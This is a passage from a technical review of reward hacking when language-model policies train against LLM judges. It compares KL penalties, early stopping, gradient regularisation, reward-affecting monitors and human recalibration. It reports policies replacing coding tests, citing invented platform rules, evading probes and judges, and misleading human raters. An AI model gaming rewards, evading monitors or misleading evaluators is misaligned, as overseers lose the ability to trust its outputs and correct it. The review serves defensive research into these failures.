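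The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model uses a trick in one answer out of 10,000, and the judge scores those answers 0.5 higher than all the others. With β at 0.1, the odds of the trick rise by a factor of about 148, and it appears in 1.5% of answers. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 22,000 and the trick appears in 69%. A penalty that is slightly too weak can therefore fail almost completely. The penalty also holds back a rare, excellent answer as strongly as it does a trick with the same score.

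Reports conflict on how well the penalty works. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a small language model as the judge. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters solved 37.5% of the test problems before training. Training lowered that to 1.9% without the penalty and raised it to 55.5% with the penalty.

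By contrast, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tried penalties with β between 0.001 and 0.1 and found no measurable gain. Mahmoud and colleagues used a penalty with β at 0.01 in all their runs, and their policies still exploited the weak judge.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the algorithms scale rewards. Liu and colleagues used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This can magnify an exploit's small reward advantage while the penalty stays the same size. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant without that division, so the same β can have a different strength relative to the reward in the two studies. The type of exploit probably matters as well. The mathematics policy got high scores from its judge by using odd formatting that the starting model would seldom produce, which makes the penalty large. An exploit written in ordinary prose may require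 much less drift from the starting model.

Another reason is that the penalty keeps answers with equal reward in the same proportions as in the starting model. If the judge accepts both a right answer and a wrong one, the penalty does not shift the model towards the right one. Li and colleagues showed this with their tiny multiplication model. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one question, training without a penalty nearly eliminated those answers. Raising β to 0.3 restored their original share of accepted answers and cut true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the starting model's mix of right and wrong answers is better than the one training would reach without it.

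### Early stopping

A developer can also save copies of the policy during training and go back to the best one. It is hard to tell which copy is best, because the last one usually has the highest proxy reward whether or not it is the best. A developer also can't rely on the stopping point from an earlier run. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues that used the same weak judge and rubrics for both policies, the panel's scores peaked at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy and at step 400 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

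These policies lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score when training stopped at the peak of the self-internalization gap, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when it stopped at the peak of the training reward. The difference is small because their decline was mild. It would be much larger for a policy like the one that fell to 1.9% on mathematics.

Early stopping selects the best checkpoint from a training run, but a different run may produce a better one. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to follow open-ended instructions and stopped each run early based on its win rate on the training prompts. A 3-billion-parameter policy started with a win rate of 26.3% against reference answers. It reached 44.2% with early stopping alone and 52.8% when they added a KL penalty. GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and judged the answers, so the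 comparison isn't independent.

### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation, the third method in the same instruction-following experiment, did better still, with a win rate of 59.2%. It steers the policy away from regions where the proxy reward changes abruptly, without limiting how far the policy can move from the starting model.

Suppose a judge gives two nearly identical answers a 9 and a 3. If real quality changes only gradually between similar answers, at least one of those scores must be badly wrong. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often means climbing a sharp peak of this kind, where a high score depends on some exact detail. A good answer should sit on a broader hill, because rewording it slightly does little harm. They therefore train the policy to maximise

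$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\gamma\,\big\lVert\nabla_{\phi}J\big\rVert^{2}$$

where *J* is the average proxy reward, φ stands for the policy's weights and γ sets the strength. The gradient ∇*J* measures how steeply the average reward changes as the weights change. It is zero at the very top of any peak, but training takes noisy steps and seldom stays exactly there, and the slopes around a sharp peak are steep.

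To apply the penalty, the software calculates the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it and calculates the gradient again on the same answers. It uses the difference between the two gradients to work out how to change the weights so that the slope becomes gentler. In one set of runs, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

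The main test with a language model judge used the GSM8K problems. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, received each problem, its correct answer and the policy's work, and scored the work from 1 to 5. A program measured true accuracy. The table also shows results when a program, rather than the judge, supplied the reward for correct answers.

| Reward and brake | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
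|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no brake | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program, no brake | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Program, KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Program, gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularisation recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy that the smaller policy lost by training with the judge instead of the program, and more than nine-tenths of what the larger policy lost. The bottom half of the table shows that the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by eight points when the reward was sound. The smaller policy's results are averages over three runs, but the larger policy's come from single runs.

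The size of the gradient may also serve as a warning sign. In the runs without a brake, it rose just as the policy began to exploit the judge. Monitoring it would take little extra computation, since training software already calculates the gradient.

The same theory may explain an earlier finding by members of this team that much of the benefit of updating a reward model came from resetting the drift penalty to the latest policy. Ackermann and colleagues found that these resets raised a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and that no fixed penalty strength matched them. Between resets, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers.

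The formal argument assumes that outputs vary continuously, which text doesn't, and that similar answers have similar quality. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a judge might give mistakenly high scores across a broad region of outputs. Gradient regularisation could then lead the policy into that region, and the problem wouldn't be visible in the gradient. They haven't seen this happen, but the invented platform rules are a plausible candidate because that trick worked with many different requests and judge prompts.

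### Monitors that affect the reward

A developer can also look for exploitation in each answer and penalise it, instead of slowing all change. A November 2026 study by Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The main task was writing programs, and a loophole let the policy replace the tests it was supposed to pass. The researchers trained ten policies for each design, all with a KL penalty. All ten policies trained without a monitor learned to use the loophole.

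One type of monitor was a language model judge given a general description of reward hacking. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. In the simplest design, an answer lost reward whenever the monitor flagged it. Most policies still exploited the loophole and also learned to avoid being flagged.

| Design | Exploitation of the loophole | Whether the policy adapted to the monitor |
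|---|---|---|
| Penalty from a probe | Most runs | Yes, first by using the probe's existing errors, then by changing its own activations |
| Penalty from a judge | Most runs | Yes, and the judge's accuracy fell |
| Small or seldom-triggered penalty | Not reduced | It had little need to, since exploitation still paid |
| Large penalty proportional to a probe's score | Reduced, but 40% of runs at the highest weight degenerated into wrong answers | Yes |
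| Dropping answers that a probe flags | Still occurred | It used existing errors but didn't change its activations |
| Dropping answers that a judge flags | No better than a penalty | Yes |
| Penalty from a more capable judge | Reduced | Less, since the judge kept more of its accuracy |

A penalty has to outweigh the reward gained from exploitation, but a larger penalty also trains the policy more strongly to avoid being flagged by the monitor. Dropping flagged answers puts less of this pressure on the policy, because the dropped answers have no effect on training.

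The kind of error again mattered more than the number of errors. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and erred at random. These simulated monitors matched or beat real monitors whose accuracy before training was at least as high. With the 90% version, exploiting the loophole earned an average reward of about 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25.

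Exploitation was also less common on easier problems, as its link to hard prompts would suggest. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on an easier set exploited the loophole, compared with all runs on the hard set.

Wong and colleagues then combined the settings that had worked better and tested them on two other tasks. They set the monitors to flag more answers, added easier problems, used a more capable judge and dropped the answers that the probe flagged. In a medical task, the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Either monitor reduced such agreement by more than 22 percentage points, to about the level of a policy trained on a reward without that flaw. In the other task, writing biographies, the reward favoured adding facts even if they were false. The improved judge cut this exploitation by 86 points, whereas the simple judge had not reduced it at all.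 The probe cut it by only 9 points, partly because it caught about 30% of the false biographies that the policy produced during training, compared with 68% of the examples the probe had been trained on. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor can't replace careful design of the task and its reward.

A monitor that affects the reward is no longer an independent check, and using another model as the check may not solve this. When policies trained against one judge until its accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges not used in that training fell by 30% to 34% on the same policies' answers. A developer who relied on any of those three to confirm that the monitor was working would have missed much of the exploitation, so there is a strong reason to have people read some of the answers too.

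## Recalibrating the judge against human judgement

In human calibration, developers compare a judge's verdicts with new human judgements, then correct the judge or the estimates based on its verdicts. A human judgement costs far more than a model's, so developers can afford to do this only periodically and on a small share of the policy's answers.

### Why the judge's own verdicts aren't enough

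Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the data produced by training cannot show whether the judge is making errors. Training depends only on the judge's verdicts, so the same verdicts produce the same data whether all the accepted answers are good or some are bad. This holds even if the developer keeps every prompt, answer, verdict, probability and gradient. An alarm that relies on those data will therefore go off just as often when nothing is wrong as when the policy is exploiting the judge.

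For the same reason, no adjustment based on these data alone can guarantee fewer bad accepted answers without also reducing the number of good ones. This includes a penalty on drift from the starting model, which uses only the policy and the judge.

The proof assumes no outside knowledge of what a good answer looks like. A second model, or an agent that reads training logs, supplies such knowledge, except where it makes the same errors as the judge.

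Moya and colleagues also ran a small test in which a 0.5-billion-parameter policy replaced the digits in a sequence according to given rules. A faulty checker looked at only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the correct ending and an incorrect beginning. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used the true verdicts on a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. Checking all the accepted answers raised this only to 97.2%. But the checks were always correct and the policy had only one trick to find, so a quarter may not be enough on a harder task.

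### Training in cycles with expert feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a cycle for tasks that experts can judge well but only in small numbers:

1. Train the policy against the judge until an expert's scores for its answers fall.
2. Stop and collect the expert's written feedback on the policy's latest answers.
3. Update the judge with this feedback.
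4. Resume training with the updated judge.

In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each. The judge started as a copy of the policy's model. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans, stood in for the human expert. It critiqued each answer in detail and scored it out of 100.

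To find the possible gain, Ye and Benton trained policies directly on the expert's scores, using roughly 100,000 of them. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{score reached}-\text{starting score}}{\text{score with direct expert training}-\text{starting score}}$$

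The sample counts in the table are relative to direct expert training.

| Judge | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original weak judge | 8% | 39% |
| Judge with rubrics rewritten from feedback | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on less feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

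The weak judge's 8% for stories and 39% for plans correspond to about 3 and 7 points. Even these figures make the judge look better than it is, because Ye and Benton used the expert's scores to pick the last checkpoint before the decline.

The rubric runs followed the cycle closely, with about 100 expert scores collected every 50 steps to detect a fall. The fine-tuning runs updated the judge at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps because policies took longer to exploit a fine-tuned judge. The smallest fine-tuning run on stories used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more for each update. Fine-tuning on a much smaller set of story critiques lowered the judge's agreement with the expert before more data raised it.

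Updating the judge after the first round of feedback improved it. Ye and Benton took the judges from successive rounds of a story run and used each to train a new policy from scratch. The judges from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the first judge, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's stories, so testing them on those stories would not have revealed the difference.

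These results show that a weak judge can learn a stronger model's standard from little feedback, but not that the standard was right, because the same expert model, Claude Opus, supplied the feedback and measured the final quality. Any trick that fooled Claude Opus could have survived every update. Even training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the answers repetitive, so Ye and Benton stopped it early. They also ran each method only once or twice.

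### Why written reasons beat bare scores

Ye and Benton trained another judge on stories to predict only the expert's score, using as many expert samples as their largest fine-tuning run. Each update brought this judge back into agreement with the expert, but within 200 steps the policy was exploiting it again. The judge that had learned from full critiques resisted exploitation for much longer. At a smaller scale, critiques without the expert's scores worked as well as critiques with them.

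A judge trained only on expert scores has to infer the reasons for them. For example, an expert might give a story 45 because its ending contradicts its opening. If several low-scoring stories also use the first person, the judge may learn to penalise the first person instead. The policy can then raise its reward by changing the narrator without fixing the plot. Training the judge on a critique that mentions the ending makes this mistake less likely.

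The judge that learned only from scores also gave its score without writing anything first, so some of the difference may come from reasoning before scoring. Such reasoning also delayed exploitation in the Meta and Yale experiments.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at Netflix that checks short messages explaining why a viewer might like a film or series. A language model revised the judge's rubric based on its mistakes. One version of this process used only the wrong verdicts, while a second also used cases where the judge had rightly rejected a message but for a different reason from the human rater's. The second version caught more bad messages on two of the three criteria, including one where the first had brought no improvement. The original rubric already worked well on the third criterion.

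No policy was training against Netflix's judge. In Ye and Benton's experiments, rubrics written from feedback helped at first, but later revisions added little, and on plans they did no better than the original instructions. Complete examples of the expert's grading mostly helped even less. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has optimised against a judge, it is hard to change the judge's verdicts with new wording. Each rubric rewrite also used only about ten critiques, whereas fine-tuning could use thousands.

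### Correcting a measurement with a small human sample

A developer who can't afford to retrain the judge can still use human verdicts to correct its measurements. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a policy's 10,000 answers, and people then check a random sample of 200. The judge accepts 80% of the sample, but the people accept 72%. The judge accepts 20 answers that the people reject and rejects 4 that they accept, so they disagree on 24 answers (12%).

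The corrected estimate adds the average difference between people and judge to the judge's overall figure:

$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i}_{0.80}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-f_j)}_{0.72-0.80}=0.72$$

Here *f* is the judge's verdict and *h* the human one, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. *N* is 10,000 and *n* is 200. The 95% margin of error is approximately

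$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.12-0.08^2}{200}}\approx 0.047$$

The corrected estimate of the policy's true acceptance rate is therefore 72%, give or take about 4.7 points. The human sample alone would also give 72%, but with a margin of 6.2 points, and people would have to check about 345 answers to reduce that to 4.7. Using the judge narrows the margin because its verdicts usually agree with the human ones, so the differences between the two vary less than the human verdicts do.

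The correction also allows for an unusually easy or hard sample. If the judge had accepted 84% of the 200 answers but still 80% of all 10,000, the corrected figure would be 80 + 72 − 84, or 68%.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to survey sampling. A modern version is called prediction-powered inference. The approach lets a developer test directly for reward hacking during training. If the judge's acceptance rate rose to 90% while the corrected figure fell to 60%, the policy would be getting worse at the real task.

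### Why training needs a different correction

The developer can't use the corrected figure of 72% to fix the rewards, because subtracting 0.08 from all of them would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. The errors that harm training vary from answer to answer. If all 20 wrongly accepted answers cited an invented authority, the policy could learn to cite one in every answer, yet the corrected figure would be the same as if the 20 had nothing in common. To remove the incentive, the developer has to retrain the judge to change the rewards for particular answers, or change the objective that training optimises.

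Xia and colleagues take the second route with debiased direct preference optimization (DB-DPO). The method uses many pairs of answers labelled by a model and a smaller set labelled by people. The model also labels the human set. If *z* is a person's choice, *ẑ* the model's choice and ℓ the usual DPO loss, the corrected loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\hat z_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\big[\ell(z_j)-\ell(\hat z_j)\big]$$

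The first term is the ordinary training loss on the model's labels. The second estimates how much that loss would change if people had supplied the labels instead. It is zero for any pair on which the person and the model agree.

Suppose the model prefers the first answer in a pair and the person prefers the second. If the policy implies an 80% chance that the first is better, its loss is 0.22 under the model's label and 1.61 under the person's. The correction adds the difference, 1.39, multiplied by the pair's weight, and training can reduce this term by moving the policy towards the person's choice. Pooling all the labels would give a weaker correction, because the model's labels would far outnumber those from people.

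The weight *w* is needed because the two sets of answers may come from different sources. A pair counts twice if the source of the model-labelled answers would produce it twice as often as the source of the human-labelled ones. Xia and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the ideal one. The bound depends on the human sample through the rate of disagreement divided by the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement halves the number of labels needed for the same effect.

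They tested the method on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, using judges they had biased towards the first answer, longer answers or text resembling the judge's own. These judges agreed with the reference labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. By default, reference labels covered 20% of the data. Training with the correction improved the reported results, bringing them close to those from training with clean labels for all the data. But the reference labels also came from models, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles real human preferences.

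DB-DPO works from a fixed set of comparisons and can correct only the errors that appear in the human-labelled sample. If the policy later learns a new way to exploit the judge, people need to label answers that use it.

Moya and colleagues corrected the objective during training, using the true verdicts on a quarter of accepted answers. Their method calculates which change to the policy's weights would make the known bad answers less likely. It then removes the part of that change that would alter how fast the judge's acceptance rate rises, and adds the rest to the ordinary update. If the acceptance rate rises as before while the share of answers that are bad but accepted falls, the share of good answers must rise faster. This reasoning assumes that the judge never rejects a good answer.

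### How often to check

Egashira and colleagues tested how often rewards must be reliable during training. In their arithmetic experiments, they replaced the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. For flaws that had only held back the policy's progress, using a correct checker on every tenth step mostly solved the problem, though training was slower. For a flaw that had made accuracy collapse, the same schedule delayed the collapse only slightly, but using a correct checker on every second step prevented it.

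The policy usually kept using the trick even then, but combined it with correct answers. The faulty checker accepted all of these responses, so every advantage on its steps was zero. Nearly all the useful learning therefore came from the steps with the correct checker.

People couldn't keep to such a schedule. Each step produced 256 answers, so a 500-step run would need 12,800 human verdicts if people checked every tenth step and 64,000 if they checked every second step. Egashira and colleagues used each correct verdict only once, as a reward, and never repaired the faulty checker. Ye and Benton instead used expert feedback to change the judge, which affected every later step, and their fine-tuned judges needed updates only every few hundred steps. The tasks and flaws were too different for a direct comparison, but retraining the judge probably makes better use of each human verdict.

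No fixed schedule of checks suits every run. Ye and Benton found that expert scores began to fall at very different points in different runs, even with the same data, and that the damage was hard to reverse. A developer can save model checkpoints between checks and use automatic warning signs to trigger extra checks.

Each check also has to be large enough to detect a change. If people accept 72 out of 100 answers, the margin of error is about 9 points. The margin of error on the difference between two such checks is about 12 points, so a fall from 72% to 66% could easily be due to chance. A developer who checks twice as often with half as many answers may get earlier but less reliable alarms.

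### Which answers people should see

The answers should come from the current policy, as the first-round judge's failure in the story experiment showed. The best way to sample them depends on what the sample is for.

A random sample is the simplest way to estimate overall quality, but it can miss rare tricks. If 1% of answers contain a new trick, a random sample of 200 will contain about two of them on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none. Two examples may not be enough for anyone to notice a pattern. A developer can therefore add answers that received unusually high scores or triggered a warning sign, and keep these separate from the random sample when estimating quality.

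Each week, Netflix samples about 300 messages that the judge accepted immediately, accepted after revision, or rejected permanently. It favours messages about new titles, where the judge has the least experience. Without the rejected messages, the sample couldn't reveal wrongful rejections.

A developer who knows each group's share of all answers can still estimate the overall approval rate from a deliberately uneven sample, by weighting each group's approval rate by its share. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 80% of answers. People would approve 87.5% of those and 10% of the rejected ones, so the overall approval rate is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 72%, however many answers they check from each group.

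Ye and Benton tried choosing the answers on which the judge's repeated scores varied most, or those on which the judge and expert disagreed most. Neither method improved the judge's agreement with the expert more than random selection did. However, they chose from only about 100 answers and used them to rewrite the judge's prompt, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning. Choosing by variation would also miss tricks that fool the judge every time, because their scores would hardly vary.

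### Judges that drift after deployment

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term "judge drift" to describe an unchanged judge agreeing less with people because the cases it scores have changed. The policy changes the cases during training, and new products, users or company rules can have the same effect in deployment.

One study tested ways to repair a judge's prompt, using shopping chatbot conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each test presented 500 turns in sequence, and by default the software tried to improve the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. Repeated revision could restore the judge's accuracy after a deliberate shift in the cases, but no revision method or schedule worked best everywhere. The software also received a human rating for every turn immediately, whereas real feedback is usually sparse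 and late.

Netflix bases its drift alarm on how much its raters disagree. At least three people label each sampled message, and their majority verdict serves as the reference. An alarm goes off if the judge's score against that reference falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's:

$$M(\text{judge}) < \mathrm{mean}(M(\text{raters}))-2\,\mathrm{sd}(M(\text{raters}))$$

If three raters score 94%, 92% and 90%, the mean is 92% and the standard deviation is 2 points, so the alarm goes off when the judge scores below 88%, two standard deviations below the mean. In a week with harder cases, the raters might score 92%, 84% and 76%, which lowers the threshold to 68%. This avoids flagging the judge for cases that people also find difficult, but it makes the alarm less sensitive as the raters' scores spread out.

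The alarm didn't go off during a five-week test with tens of millions of Netflix members, but reviewers kept finding faults that didn't show up in the agreement scores. Some messages compared two stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural backgrounds, and others met every required criterion but still read oddly. The judge was following its criteria, but they were incomplete. When such a fault recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judge use. A developer who collected only pass-or-fail labels under the old guidelines could miss these faults indefinitely.

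### Calibration that fits its own small sample

Calibration can fail even when no policy is exploiting the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six rounds of work on a judge that rated the quality of code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. With its original instructions, the judge matched the reference score exactly in 46.3% of cases. Four rounds of stricter definitions, rules for known defects and added checking steps left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%. In the sixth round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%.

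With 54 cases, each counts for nearly 2 percentage points, so the first five rounds differed by at most two cases. The final judge matched human judgement on three more cases than the original did. This is weak evidence that the new output order helped, and no evidence that the four rounds of rewriting did.

The same report describes a judge that agreed with the reference on 80% of a 15-case tuning set but only 51.9% of the full set. Tuning to the 15 cases probably explains much of the gap, but a sample of 15 would be unreliable even without tuning, because 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with true agreement from about 52% to 96%. The labels also came from different sources, since senior engineers had scored the 15 cases and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39.

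A judge can also move closer to human scores while becoming useless. In an early version of Wahi's system, an automatic optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing a readable score, so the software recorded a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because human scores clustered near 3. If this judge had supplied rewards for GRPO, every advantage would have been zero. A calibration test for a training judge should therefore measure whether the judge ranks answers to the same prompt in the same order as people do, as well as how close its scores are on average. For this reason, Ye and Benton compared the judge's advantages with the expert's, but they needed roughly 1,000 expert scores to measure the correlation cleanly.

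Developers who combine several judges face the same shortage of labels. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) recommend dividing human labels between choosing the judges, fitting the rule that combines them, and validating the result. The most flexible rule is a table with a separate estimate for every pattern of verdicts. Seven judges that each accept or reject an answer can produce 128 patterns, so 200 labels would provide fewer than two per pattern on average.

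Across four benchmarks and several label budgets, simpler rules had lower error than the table in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 11 of those 16. The table did better in an artificial test where quality depended on how six judges' verdicts combined, once there were enough labels to cover the patterns. A developer with few labels should start with a simple rule and adopt a more complex one only if it does better on held-out labels.

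In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) calculate how far to rely on the judges when ranking items from pairwise comparisons. With *n* human comparisons of *m* items, the expected error from human data alone is about (*m* − 1)/(2*n*). If the human data only have to scale the judges' shared ranking, the error is about 1/(2*n*) plus a penalty Δ for the judges' misalignment with people. For 20 items and 200 human comparisons, the two errors are 0.0475 and 0.0025 + Δ, so the judges help if Δ is below 0.045. With 2,000 human comparisons, they help only if Δ is below 0.0045. Collecting more comparisons from the same judges doesn't reduce Δ, so the estimate should rely more on human data as they accumulate.

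### The limits of human evaluators

Human judgement is also a fallible reference. People disagree about what makes a good story, and a majority vote hides that disagreement without resolving it. People also make mistakes on questions with right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset of human verdicts on steps in mathematical solutions.

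Software can corrupt correct human labels too. Wahi describes a program that recorded some contract clauses as acceptable although reviewers had written that they broke the rules. An agent correctly reported that one contract lacked required tax clauses, but because of the faulty label, the report was counted as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to improve the score. Calibrating a judge on those labels would have taught it the same mistake.

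Cost limits the method most on tasks that require expertise. If an expert needs fifteen minutes to read a research plan and write a useful critique, the 3,000 critiques used to start Ye and Benton's smaller run on plans would take 750 hours, and each update would add 375 more. Having three experts read every plan to reveal disagreements would triple those hours. The method requires much less expert time than collecting 100,000 expert scores, but it is still expensive for a small team.

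The deeper objection to relying on human judgement is that a policy can learn to persuade people as well as models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on human approval could make a model more convincing without making it more correct. Later evidence supports this. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, participants rated a misleading assistant about as highly as an honest one until they learned whether their purchase met their needs. People with biomedical training did no better than chance at spotting the grant abstracts that Bou and colleagues' policy had made up.

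In all of these failures, the evaluators couldn't check the claims they were judging. A buyer who later learns the product's specifications can correct a rating, and judging after simulated consequences uses the same idea. Evaluators with more time, access to sources or a critic's list of possible errors should also be harder to mislead, though a persuasive critic could mislead them too. Asking more people to read the same unverifiable abstract would mostly add votes from people who can't check it either.

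People don't necessarily make the same errors as language models, however. gpt-oss-120b gave full marks to the refusal that cited an invented platform rule, but the user who had asked for an essay would have seen at once that there wasn't one. Human checks are most useful where people have information the judge lacks, such as what they wanted, what happened when they followed the advice, or whether a cited rule exists.
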